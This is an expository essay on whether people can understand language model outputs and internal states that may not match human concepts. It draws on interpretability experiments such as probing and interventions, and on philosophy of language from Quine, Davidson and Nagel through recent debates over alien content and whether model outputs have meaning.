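# Whether Language Model Outputs Lacking Human Conceptual Structure Can Be Understood

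## What the question asks

The question is whether, and in what sense, people can understand the text a language model writes if the model groups things differently from people. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, and usually trained further to follow instructions or solve problems. It can answer questions and write essays in prose that reads like a person's, but nobody writes down the steps it follows. Training adjusts a very large collection of numbers until the predictions improve, and does not require those numbers to sort the world as people do. People think with concepts, which are ways of grouping cases that a thinker or system can apply to new cases and use in inference or computation. Human categories, such as "bird" and "refusal", are groupings that people already have and can state.

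Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 model outputs "8". Any reader can follow that answer, but a person who gave it would have thought of a spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Understanding the answer might therefore also mean knowing whether anything inside the model represented a spider, and how changing that representation would affect the answer. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) examined both in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their method ranks words by how strongly an internal state disposes the model to output them, now or later in the text. Midway through the computation, it picked out "spider". When they replaced the spider component of that state with the one for "ant" and left everything else unchanged, the model answered "6".

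In this example, the words, the procedure (find the animal, then its legs) and the intermediate state are all recognisably human, but any of them could have been unfamiliar. Reasoning models write a chain of thought before the final answer, and it can drift into strings that nobody can follow. The words may also be plain while the procedure behind them is strange, as when a network adds two numbers correctly by steps that no school teaches. Or the procedure may use internal states that fit no human category. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical state that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch that changes a computer program's result. "Violated expectation" roughly covers the list, but the model might be tracking something narrower for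 which people have no word.

A model's output can be unfamiliar in one respect, such as its notation, without being unfamiliar in another, such as its content. For example, a private shorthand that nobody else can read may record an ordinary shopping list.

### Translation, mechanism and prediction

"Understanding" can mean several things, which are often confused. Understanding by translation is being able to say what an output or internal state means in human concepts. Understanding by mechanism is being able to state the steps that produced an output, whether or not people would reason that way. Understanding by prediction is being able to predict and change what a model does without saying what its states mean.

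A person can know what a signal means, know the mechanism that produces it, or be able to predict it, without having the other two kinds of understanding. Suppose a warning lamp shaped like a horseshoe with an exclamation mark in it comes on in a car. The driver finds it in the manual and learns that it means low tyre pressure. She has a translation, but she does not know how the car detects the problem and could not have predicted yesterday that the lamp would come on today. An engineer who wrote one part of the car's software knows that a computer compares the speeds of the wheels and switches on an output when one wheel turns faster than the rest by a set margin. He has the mechanism, but nobody told him what the output is for, and he does not know what on the road makes a wheel speed up. The driver's young son knows neither the meaning nor the mechanism. He has noticed that the lamp comes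 on about once a month and goes out after his mother spends five minutes with a hose at the petrol station, so he can predict it and knows how to get rid of it.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes behavioural, algorithmic and representational interpretability. Behavioural interpretability analyses inputs and outputs, algorithmic interpretability looks for the algorithm, and representational interpretability looks for internal representations. Conceptual interpretability, a branch of the representational kind, looks for the concepts a system uses, such as "cat" or "plus". These categories correspond only loosely to prediction, mechanism and translation, since people can also predict a model's behaviour by changing its internal states, which goes beyond analysing inputs and outputs.

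In one sense, people already know the mechanism of every model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it and the physical implementation of that algorithm. Researchers know a neural network's implementation exactly and could print out every multiplication, but the printout would not help anyone understand the model. A useful account of mechanism has to describe the algorithm, compressed enough for a person to follow. It also has to describe the algorithm the model itself uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider an explanation fully faithful only if its intermediate stages, as well as its outputs, match the model's.

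Researchers disagree about whether prediction alone counts as understanding. For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, understanding a phenomenon means grasping an accurate explanation of it, and a predictor that offers no explanation is like an oracle, which people can trust only on its track record. Pierucci and colleagues are more generous. They hold that someone who knows which inputs activate a state, which other states lie near it and what follows from changing it has understood a good deal, even if there is no compact answer to what the state represents. Some practitioners have moved towards prediction for practical reasons. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described how his team at Google DeepMind turned from complete reverse-engineering to work that it can test on current models, and pointed to a case in which simple changes to activations had worked better than complex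 methods. But prediction holds only as far as someone has checked, and if a method stops working, a person who can only predict has nothing further to try.

### From text to numbers and back

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, pieces from a fixed vocabulary that include both whole words and fragments. In Claude Sonnet 4.5's vocabulary, "crookedly" contains the tokens "ook" and "edly", which don't match the way a dictionary would divide the word. The network then replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers from a table it learned in training.

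From there every position in the text has its own running list of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues describe it as a shared memory that every layer of the network reads from and writes to. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the list. Part of that update comes from attention, an operation that brings in information from earlier positions, so that the state at "is" can depend on "webs" several tokens back. The list of numbers at one layer and one position is an activation. At the first layer it holds little more than the identity of the current token. At the last layer it holds what the model needs for its prediction, which one multiplication extracts:

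scores = W_U × h_final

Here h_final is the final activation, normally after rescaling, and W_U is the unembedding matrix, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. A standard function turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again for the next one. In the spider example, "8" had the highest score.

The input and output of this process are tied to human text, but the activations in between are long lists of unlabeled numbers. If there is anything like a concept of a spider, it has to be in those activations. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or patterns in the activations that respond to some property of the text. A direction is also a list of numbers, d, and the strength of the feature in an activation h is the sum of the products of their matching entries, d · h. As Pierucci and colleagues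 recount, Arditi and co-workers found such a direction for refusal. Removing it from a model's activations made the model refuse far less often, and adding it made the model refuse more.

### Finding information and showing its use

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model's activations carry information about each word's part of speech. They label many words as nouns, verbs and so on, run the sentences through the model, record the activations and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recover the labels from them. Belinkov (2021) defines the method formally in *Probing Classifiers*. The model f produces an activation f_l(x) at layer l for input x, and the probe g maps f_l(x) to a property z. Researchers train g separately from f, without using the model's own task. A high score for g shows that f_l(x) carries information about z, but that inference needs a control because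 a flexible probe can memorise its training examples. Hewitt and Liang, whose work Belinkov reviews, trained the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracted its score from the score on the real labels.

What the probe leaves open is whether the model does anything with the information. An intervention addresses this: researchers change an internal state on purpose and observe how the output changes. Geiger and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to work by hand. A network adds three numbers i, j and k. It computes three internal values,

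a = i + j, b = i + j + k, c = k,

and its output is 0·a + 1·b + 0·c. For the input 3, 4, 5 the internal values are 7, 12 and 5, and the output is 12. A probe on a recovers i + j perfectly for every input. It would be natural to conclude that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third to the result, as a person might. Now set a to 100. The output is still 12, because a has a weight of zero. Set b to 20 and the output becomes 20. The subtotal is there, the probe finds it without error, and it has no effect on the answer.

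Trained networks show the same gap. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) studied BERT, an older language model that predicts words from the context on both sides. A probe could recover coarse part-of-speech labels from BERT's activations with 92 percent accuracy. It could also tell whether a word began a phrase with 85 percent accuracy, where always guessing the more common answer would score 59 percent. The researchers then deleted the directions that carried each property. Deleting the part-of-speech directions reduced BERT's accuracy at recovering words from 94 to 62 percent, while deleting the same number of random directions lowered it only to 90 percent. Deleting the phrase-start directions left accuracy almost unchanged, at 94.2 percent compared with 94.0 before. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much the deletion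 reduced BERT's accuracy.

More recently, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) repeated the finding with finer tools in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They took a probe that detects truth in Google's Gemma-2-9B and broke it down into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. Only about 12 percent of the probe's top features were also among those to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Removing features from this shared group flipped the answer on up to 27 percent of statements, compared with 6 percent for features that mattered only to the probe and 1 percent for random features. The probe's top features therefore have some effect on the answer, but they are a poor guide to what drives it.

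A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer networks on strings of nested brackets, where the right closing bracket depends on the most recent one still open. A probe could estimate nesting depth fairly well, but deleting the depth directions did not lower accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the network's attention to the matching open bracket lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points, compared with about 1 for a random block. Yet the depth directions do help steer attention, as Sharma and colleagues found when they intervened on the quantities that determine where it goes. The deletion result alone would have wrongly suggested that the network computes depth without using it. Elazar and colleagues likewise suggest that BERT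 may have stopped using phrase boundaries before the layer they altered.

Successful interventions can mislead too. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby et al., 2024) describes two ways that removing a property can go wrong. The removal may be incomplete, so that the model can still recover the property, or it may be unselective, so that the damage comes from losing a correlated property. This is why it is important to compare the results with those of random deletions.

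Together, these pieces give a workable standard for saying that an activation represents something. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding: the activation carries information about a property, the model uses that information, and an intervention can make the activation misrepresent, so that the model treats an input as having a property it lacks. The exchange of "spider" for "ant" is an example of misrepresentation. The same kind of exchange also redirected the answer on 70 percent of 50 similar prompts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The failures on the rest may reflect the method as much as the model.

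### Three possible answers

There may be nothing to understand. On this view, a model recombines patterns of words, and the reader supplies any meaning found in the result. The spider experiment is some evidence against this view but doesn't refute it, because a sceptic can accept that the internal state exists and has a causal role, yet still deny that it is about spiders.

Others expect the concepts to be human ones in an unfamiliar form, and think enough work will let people state them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a broader hope of this kind the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its weak version, people can understand most of what is important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, and in its strong version, all of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the principle as a conjecture, do not argue that it is true, and say that their field depends on some version of it.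 The principle allows for concepts that people lack today, provided that people could acquire them.

The remaining possibility is that some of a model's concepts are machine-only, meaning that the model represents and uses distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. Pierucci and colleagues, who call these concepts xeno-representations, begin with a counting argument. A property of a model's internal states is a way of dividing those states into two groups. If there are infinitely many states, there are more such divisions than there are finite descriptions in any language, so some divisions have no description. A real computer has only finitely many states, but N states still give 2^N divisions, and listing the members of one may take more space than anybody has. Nearly all of these divisions are arbitrary and of no use to any model, as the researchers stress, so the argument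 shows that machine-only concepts could exist but leaves open whether trained models contain any.

The answer depends largely on whether "no adequate concept" means that people don't have the concept yet or that they could never acquire it. Nobody in 1600 had the concept of a gene, but people later learned it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve the term "alien concepts" for concepts that people could never grasp. Saying that a model has alien concepts is therefore a much stronger claim than saying it has learned something new.

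The available evidence is also skewed toward human concepts. Probes need labels, which people supply, so they can find only categories that people already have. The many human concepts found inside models therefore don't show whether models contain little else or researchers have looked for little else. Pierucci and colleagues propose first finding a structure that recurs across many contexts, then showing by intervention that it has specific effects, and only then trying to name it. If every name fits badly while the structure and its effects stay stable, the structure is a candidate for a concept that only machines have. It would remain a candidate for some time, because it is hard to tell whether the right description doesn't exist or just hasn't been found.

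## Could there be a language that people cannot translate?

Philosophers have long argued about whether there could be a whole language that people could not translate. The best-known argument against this possibility is in Donald Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). Roughly, he held that we can count something as a language only if we can interpret most of it. If he was right, and if a language model's output means anything, then its meaning can't be wholly foreign to us.

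### Translating from scratch

Davidson drew on the work of W. V. Quine, who in *Word and Object* (1960) imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has ever translated. A rabbit runs past and one of them says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that it means "rabbit" and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions. People agree whenever a rabbit is there. But they would agree on exactly the same occasions if the word meant an undetached part of a rabbit or a temporal stage of one (a brief stretch of its life), because both are present whenever a rabbit is. Pointing doesn't help, since nobody can point at a rabbit without pointing at part of one.

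The obvious next question is "Is this the same rabbit as that?", because two parts of one rabbit are different parts but the same rabbit. The encyclopedia entry *Quine Willard van Orman 1908* explains that the linguist can't ask this until she decides which local expressions mean "same". A different decision would give a different answer about "gavagai". Quine concluded that several complete translations could fit everything the speakers do and still disagree about countless sentences.

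He also argued that reference is inscrutable, meaning that even a full list of the true sentences doesn't settle what the words refer to. Take a world with three objects: a rabbit, a stone and a tree. "Flop" names the rabbit, "Crag" names the stone, and "is furry" applies only to the rabbit. Now reinterpret every word by a rule π that moves each reference along by one:

π(rabbit) = stone, π(stone) = tree, π(tree) = rabbit.

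"Flop" now refers to the stone, "Crag" refers to the tree, and "is furry" applies only to the stone. "Flop is furry" was true and still is. "Crag is furry" was false and still is. The trick works for any object a and any predicate F, because π never sends two objects to the same place:

a is in F if and only if π(a) is in π(F).

*Ontological relativity II* (2019), a lecture handout on Quine, gives a version for the real world, in which π maps each object to everything except that object. "Harry" then refers to the world minus Harry, "is tall" applies to the world minus any tall thing, and "Harry is tall" is true in exactly the same cases as before. English speakers could reinterpret each other's English in the same way.

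Quine's linguist has too many translations, while a reader faced with a machine-only concept would have none. But if, as Quine argued, the evidence never singles out one translation, the most anyone can ask is that a translation fit what the speakers say and do as a whole. Davidson used this standard when he asked whether there could be a language that no translation fits.

### Davidson's argument

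Davidson argued against the idea of a conceptual scheme, a system of categories through which a person or culture is supposed to see the world. If schemes can differ radically, one person's beliefs may have no counterparts in another's. His argument against complete failure of translation is roughly as follows.

1. Two groups have different schemes only if they speak languages that neither can translate into the other's.
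2. To make sense of an untranslatable language, people need a test for being a language that does not rely on translation.
3. The candidates are that a language organises the world or experience, or that it fits them.
4. A language can organise the world or experience only by sorting the things in them. To recognise that it does so, an interpreter has to pick out many of the same things, and can then translate much of the language.
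5. To fit the world, or the whole of possible experience, is just to be true.
6. People do not understand truth, as applied to a language, independently of translation.
7. So "largely true but not translatable" is not a test that anyone can use, and the idea of a wholly untranslatable language makes no sense.

Davidson used a closet to illustrate the point about organising. A person can arrange the shoes and shirts in it, but would be baffled if asked to organise the closet itself without arranging its contents.

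For the link between truth and translation he relied on the logician Alfred Tarski. Tarski required that a theory of truth for a language L entail, for every sentence s of L, a statement of the form

s is true in L if and only if p,

where p translates s into the language of the theory. For German, one such statement is: "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. Someone who can't translate a sentence can't fill in the right-hand side. Davidson thought that Tarski's requirement captured the best intuition anyone has about truth, and so saw little hope for a test that separates truth from translation.

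Davidson then turned to partial failure of translation. Suppose a ketch sails by and a friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Both boats have two masts, but the rear one stands in a different place. The friend may have misjudged the boat, but if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he more likely uses the word "yawl" differently. Interpreters often use what they know about a speaker's beliefs to work out what he means. Someone who knows neither the speakers' beliefs nor their meanings can't do this, because she needs each to work out the other. She can start only by assuming that the speakers are right about most things. Davidson called this assumption charity, and thought that interpreters have no choice about making it. Even then, an odd sentence may reveal an odd opinion or an odd concept, and no principle settles which. He concluded that nobody could be in a position to judge that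 others had radically different concepts.

Davidson's argument is of limited use here because he allowed for local failures of translation. He accepted that a language may have predicates with no counterpart in another language, and said that people can make sense of such a gap because they translate so much of what surrounds it. A machine-only concept in a model that otherwise writes intelligible English would be a gap of this sort. The argument rules out a model whose every sentence is untranslatable, but few people suspect that any model is like that.

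The argument's other limit is that it infers what could exist from what an interpreter could recognise. Tarski's requirement applies to someone writing a theory of truth in English. If she can't translate a sentence, she can't state its truth conditions, but the sentence may still have them.

### What a nine-year-old cannot grasp

Thomas Nagel attacked this step in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He took Davidson to believe that whatever exists must be something people could conceive, and called that a form of idealism because it limits reality to what human minds can conceive. In his reply, as Edward (2009) reconstructs it in *Nagel on Conceivability*, Nagel imagines people who permanently have the mental age of nine. They will never understand some truths that others understand, because they can't acquire the concepts. There could equally be beings who stand to ordinary adults as adults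 stand to these people, with concepts that no adult could acquire.

Edward objects that this shows why the possibility is intuitive but doesn't answer the reason Davidson gave, which was Tarski's link between truth and translation. He also thinks that Nagel confused what a language can express with what its speakers can understand. For example, a child who knows the rules of chess asks why a player resigned. The players explain that the opponent could force checkmate in four moves, and show how on the board. They use only ideas the child has, such as "king" and "move", but she can't follow, and tests suggest that she never will in a position this complicated. Davidson could therefore admit that superior beings know things people will never understand, and still hold that their sentences have translations, though people wouldn't understand those either.

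I find that a cold comfort for anyone who hoped to read them.

A model could baffle its readers in two ways. It might use a concept that people lack, or it might combine familiar concepts in a way too complicated for anyone to follow. Only the first would involve an alien concept in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense.

Nagel's example still shows that failing to understand something is poor evidence that there is nothing to understand. A nine-year-old has good reason to think that adults mean something even when she can't follow them. But her reason also supports Davidson, because it rests on the large part of adult talk that she does understand. Someone who understood none of it would have much less evidence that adults meant anything. Scholars count Linear A, a script from Bronze Age Crete, as writing although nobody has deciphered it, but they also assume that its writers had recognisably human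 concerns, which nobody is entitled to assume in advance about a machine.

### Alien content

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that ChatGPT understands questions and answers them in ordinary English. In a chapter they label speculative, they add that AI systems might also have alien content, content that people can't express. Suppose lifespans in a community are falling and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and traffic logs, and picks out a factor present in some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor may be a disease that nobody has named yet. Or it may cut across "disease", "violence" and every other category people have, so that they wouldn't know what sort of thing to look for.

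Cappelen and Dever expect a follower of Quine and Davidson to reply that a translator can always produce some translation, and they give two answers. First, a translator might see that a system is sorting objects intelligently and still find that no human category sorts them the same way. Second, Davidson's method might not apply at all, because it requires a speaker with beliefs and desires, and an AI system might have neither. The second answer is more fundamental, since the method starts from the sentences that a speaker holds true.

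Cappelen and Dever cite evidence from real models, a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 described what activates individual neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much older model. GPT-4 linked one neuron to "truth, skin, or sun", and its descriptions captured a substantial range of behaviour for only a small fraction of the neurons. This is weak evidence of alien content. A single neuron can respond to several unrelated human concepts, so a poor description may only mean that the neuron was the wrong unit to describe. Cappelen and Dever themselves warn against inferring contents directly from such results.

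"Alien content" can mean several different things, which Matti Eklund distinguishes in *AI and Alien Languages*. The mildest is an unfamiliar predicate, like Nelson Goodman's "grue". Something is grue if someone observes it before some future time t and it is green, or if nobody observes it before t and it is blue. An emerald on display today is grue, but an equally green emerald that miners first dig up after t is not. The category seems perverse, but anyone can learn the definition, and "grue" works grammatically just as "green" does. Other predicates of this type might be too intricate for people to learn. Eklund still doesn't count them as alien, because a language that contained them would have the same structure as English. The factor behind the falling lifespans is a predicate of this type.

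A more radical possibility is a language whose sentences are true or false but contain no names or predicates, only expressions of some unfamiliar logical category. A language that describes things without sentences that have truth conditions would be more radical still. Cappelen and Dever suggest, for instance, that GPT-3's outputs might express constraints on probabilities. Eklund notes that a lack of truth conditions needn't be very strange in itself, since some philosophers already think that moral sentences express attitudes and describe nothing. It would be strange for a sentence to describe the world, much as "the cat is asleep" does, and yet have no truth conditions.

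### Eklund's two tests

It is easy to invent a system that seems to qualify. Of any such invention, Eklund asks whether it is a system of representation at all and, if so, whether it is really alien.

He applies them to a language devised by Agustín Rayo, in which every sentence is a string of symbols of one type. The string picks out a set of possible worlds, somewhat as coordinates pick out a point, and no symbol refers to an object or ascribes a property. A sceptic about representation can say that matching strings to sets of worlds is easy. Anyone could match pebbles to sets of worlds, and the pebbles still wouldn't describe anything.

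A language can look alien but still be translatable into English. For example, a language might permit the sentence "Socrates Plato", which is ungrammatical in English. If its speakers had a convention that two names side by side mean that their bearers are identical, the sentence would mean that Socrates is Plato, which is false. Similarly, "Mortal senile wise" could mean that something is mortal, senile and wise.

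Eklund lists three approaches to what would make the difference more than superficial, without settling on one. A superficialist holds that there is nothing deeper to find, so matching sentences with sets of possible worlds is enough for representation, and an odd surface form is enough for alienness. The second approach is based on what propositions are. If every basic proposition consists of objects and a property or relation, then no language can express an alien one. The third is based on how the user thinks. If the speaker of "Socrates Plato" thinks it in a form like "Socrates is identical to Plato", the language differs from ours only superficially.

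The approach through the user's mind also allows for the opposite of "Socrates Plato", sentences that look familiar but are alien underneath. Eklund takes from Gabe Dupre the view that people learn language with the help of innate structures specific to language, while deep learning relies on general learning mechanisms. If that is right, a model's sentences might look exactly like English but have a different structure, or no linguistic structure at all.

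Eklund says it is very unclear whether this is plausible. It relies on the approach through the user's mind, which he thinks is shaky. Model output also follows rules about which strings are well formed, and differences between kinds of expression explain those rules, as they do in English. A general learner could also simply learn the structure of English. The deletion experiments on BERT give his doubts some support, since that model relied on something close to a human grammatical category. Eklund is more confident about a language that AI systems might develop for themselves, since nothing would push it towards human structure. He believes that alien languages are possible, mainly because he has found no good argument that they aren't.

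### Communicating without translation

Cappelen and Dever think that if a system did have alien content, people could still deal with it in two ways, which they call bridging and integration.

Bridging means finding some human content that corresponds to the alien content without being identical to it. The human content might be similar or might overlap, as a verbal description captures part of what a painting shows. Where neither works, people can look for a systematic mapping. For example, "ouch" expresses pain while "I am in pain" reports it, so they differ in meaning, but someone who treats every "ouch" as a report can still follow most conversations. To find such a mapping for a machine, people would ask what role the content plays in the system, such as guiding its actions, and which human content best fills that role. If a system has no concept of harm, its designers can't give it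 a rule against harming people in those words, but they could check whether one of its own concepts depends on facts about human flourishing.

Integration means acquiring the content. People could coin a word, "gloobish", and let the machine fix its meaning. If "gloobish" means "has whatever feature the system picks out when its red light flashes", people gain a label but no insight. Cappelen and Dever compare this to someone who knows no Greek defining a word as whatever the opening of the *Iliad* means. They want "gloobish" to mean the feature itself instead, with the machine serving only to connect the word to it, much as a person can use "elm" to mean elms and leave it to botanists to tell elms from other trees. They are unsure that this can work with a machine, because such deference may require a speaker who knows things, or conventions that a machine can't join.

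Bridging gives an approximate translation, and there is no general way to tell how much it leaves out. With the flashing-light definition, people could at most learn to predict when the light comes on and what follows. Full integration would extend human language, and the concept would then no longer be exclusive to machines.

### One world or several

Davidson's argument has also led to a direct dispute about language models. In 2024 the philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi argued that a model has no access to the things words refer to, but builds its own representational world by organising its representations of words into a coherent whole. She called this "a world" as opposed to "the world".

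Shane Denson (2025), in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, replied that this separate world is a conceptual scheme in Davidson's sense, and is no more coherent than the others. When a model invents a citation, readers can see the mistake only because they take most of the text to be about the same books and people they know. Denson argues that the text is connected to their world because the model learned from writers who lived in it, and those writers' collective beliefs shape its output. He grants that nobody can translate between English and the numbers inside a model, but he doesn't count this as a failure of translation because the numbers, like the electrochemical activity in a brain, aren't a language.

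Fazi (2025), in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, maintains that people and models share tokens, but not necessarily what the tokens mean. An invented citation is a mistake by human standards, she says, but the model has done what it always does and produced a likely continuation. She distinguishes a human world, a machine world, and a shared world that people and models have to construct. She also rejects Davidson's assumption that interpreting means translating. Following the philosophers of science Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, she holds that two ways of thinking can lack a common measure and people can still compare them, with difficulty.

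Denson argues convincingly that anyone who takes a model's sentence about Paris as true or false has to take it as being about Paris. But that tells us little about how the model groups things internally, which is Fazi's subject, and she offers no measurements of it either. The spider experiment bears on both positions. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer as a person would expect, so in this case the model's representations are related in ways that people recognise at once. Fazi can accept this, since words could be related in these ways without any contact with spiders. But the result does count against the idea that human and machine representations generally lack a common measure.

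### Looking inside the speaker

Quine's linguist and Davidson's interpreter work from what speakers say and do. Chalmers points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that an interpreter need not be limited to this evidence. In the 1970s David Lewis restated the interpreter's problem as working out what an imaginary man called Karl believes, desires and means, given all the physical facts about him, including those about his brain. This is hardly practical for people because nobody has the facts, but researchers have nearly all of them for a neural network, including its weights, its activations and what it would do with other inputs. Chalmers therefore proposes a computational version of the problem, which starts from these facts and relevant facts about the environment.

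The aim is to find a system's propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing that something is so or wanting it to be so. Knowing that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active isn't enough, since the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and could have either as a goal or as a prediction. Chalmers would like a running log of such states. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, then a judgement with 80 percent confidence that a certain queen move wins, then the goal of making that move.

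To work out what the numbers represent, Chalmers draws on two principles common in theories of mental content. By the first, which concerns information, a state represents cats if it occurs when cats are around, under the right conditions, and by the second, which concerns use, it represents cats if it drives further processing and behaviour directed at cats. These principles match the probes and interventions that researchers already use. Chalmers also loosens the notion of an attitude so that it requires no mind, and even a thermostat has a goal in this sense. This helps with Cappelen and Dever's worry that interpretation can't start on a system without beliefs or desires, because such a system may have states that are similar enough to them.

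Access to a model's internals weakens the part of Davidson's argument that seemed safest. He thought that any evidence that people couldn't interpret an activity would also be evidence that it wasn't speech, though he accepted that this claim needed argument. The claim is plausible when behaviour is the only evidence, because an interpreter who finds no translation has little else to show that there was anything to translate. But researchers who can examine the internals could find a stable state of the kind that Pierucci and colleagues look for. They would then have evidence that the model represents something, even before they had words for what it represents. Chalmers allows that some propositions may have no expression in human language, and that a log might need new notation to record them, perhaps imperfectly.

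A defender of Davidson can answer that such a state is a mechanism, not a sentence, so calling it a representation assumes that somebody could say what it represents. The information principle partly supports this answer, because nobody can label inputs for a machine-only concept as they can for cats. Researchers can collect the inputs that activate the state, but that describes the state by its own behaviour.

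Access to the internals does not solve Quine's problem either. It might help with "gavagai", since a speaker whose internal count stays at one while a whole rabbit hops past is probably not counting its parts. The permutation is harder to rule out, because it changes what all the states are about while leaving every relation between them intact. Ruling it out requires a further principle, such as that a state is about the rabbit that caused it and not about the rest of the universe. Chalmers acknowledges that nobody yet has a complete theory of this kind.

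## The argument that fluent output means nothing, and other explanations of fluency

Davidson's argument applies to a model's output only if the output means something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that it doesn't. On their view a chatbot's answers have no literal meaning at all, alien or familiar. The argument has two premises:

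1. An expression has a literal meaning only if whoever produces it has certain intentions and beliefs.
2. Language models can't have intentions and beliefs of the right kind.

### Why meaning might need intentions

The case for the first premise starts with ambiguity. Sita mistakes a piece of sports equipment in a window for a flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is, so they take her to be talking about sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false. If so, her intention fixed what "bat" meant, even though every listener understood it differently.

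Not every word is ambiguous, so they add a more general argument. Marks and sounds have no meaning by themselves, and any set of them could belong to infinitely many languages. Conventions narrow this down, but a speaker must still be following one set rather than another. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English and may be about a car in British English. The attitudes that settle which conventions a speaker is following needn't be conscious. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and her implicit intention consists in the first concept having led her to speak.

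Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend the second premise by describing how models work. A model's tokens often aren't units of meaning. The string "bat" gets the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about. The same type of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in it records that its numbers stand for words. Training rewards only the prediction of tokens, so any implicit beliefs a model has are about which tokens tend to follow which.

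Some of this is true only of the first step. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) explains that only a word's initial embedding ignores the context. In later layers, the activation at "bat" can depend on whether the question was about flying mammals or cricket. Training can also restore information that tokenising removes. In *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each correctly spelled more than 99 percent of 1,000 words that enter the model as a single token.

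The spider experiment is a bigger problem for the second premise. Hattiangadi and Schoubye define an implicit intention as a connection from an internal representation to behaviour, and the "spider" state had such a connection to the answer "8". They can reply that a model's internal states, like words, are open to infinitely many interpretations, but Quine's permutations suggest that the states of Sita's brain are too. To defend the second premise, they therefore need to explain why her states have a definite content and the model's don't, and facts about tokenising don't explain this.

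### Ersatz meaning

Hattiangadi and Schoubye use an example to explain how outputs that mean nothing can still be so useful. They imagine an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like the sentence about the bat. Sita may know exactly how the trail came about, but she will still read it as English, and one of the sentence's two meanings will come to mind. In effect, she pretends that a competent English speaker wrote it. Ersatz meaning is the meaning a reader assigns through such pretence.

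They think people read chatbots in the same way. Suppose someone asks whether any mammals can fly, and the model outputs that a bat is a mammal and can fly. Nothing settles what "bat" means in that output, so reading it as sports equipment would be unhelpful but not, strictly, a misunderstanding. The reader takes it to mean the animal because the answer would otherwise be irrelevant and obviously false. She picks the reading from which she can expect to learn the most, and often she does learn something true.

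On this view, no translation of a model's output could be right or wrong about what the model meant. People could still understand the output by learning what mechanism produced it or by predicting it, since neither requires the output to have a meaning.

Ersatz meaning explains why readers see sentences in the output, but not why the most helpful reading is so often true. People could read ant trails just as charitably, but nobody relies on those readings for information. Something about how models produce text must account for the difference.

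### Borrowed meaning

An obvious explanation is that people wrote the training text and meant something by it. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, develop this idea by comparing models with photocopiers. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, even if the page blew into a faulty copier by accident. The copier has no intentions, but the copy has derivative meaning because a causal chain links it to an author who did have them.

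Models often produce sentences that nobody has written before, and Lederman and Mahowald approach these through two simpler programs. The first picks single words at random from human text. Each "Shakespeare" it prints refers to the poet, but a string of such words isn't a meaningful sentence, even if by luck it looks like one. The second copies a whole sentence and changes a name. From a sentence about Shakespeare's birth it might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful. This program reliably preserves whatever makes the words a meaningful sentence. Grammar alone can't be enough, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but unintelligible. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the program preserves intelligibility. Models trained on intelligible text also produce intelligible text, while models trained on gibberish would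 very probably produce gibberish.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models are sensitive only to statistics. They imagine that the people who wrote the training text had spoken English*, a language with the same sentences as English but very different meanings. The model would have learned the same weights and produced the same outputs. This is true, but a photocopier would also produce the same copies in either case, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies are meaningful. English* is also intelligible to its speakers, so the example doesn't show that models are insensitive to intelligibility. Their better point is that a model recombines text, while a photocopier leaves it unchanged. But the name-swapping program recombines text too, and its output still seems to mean something.

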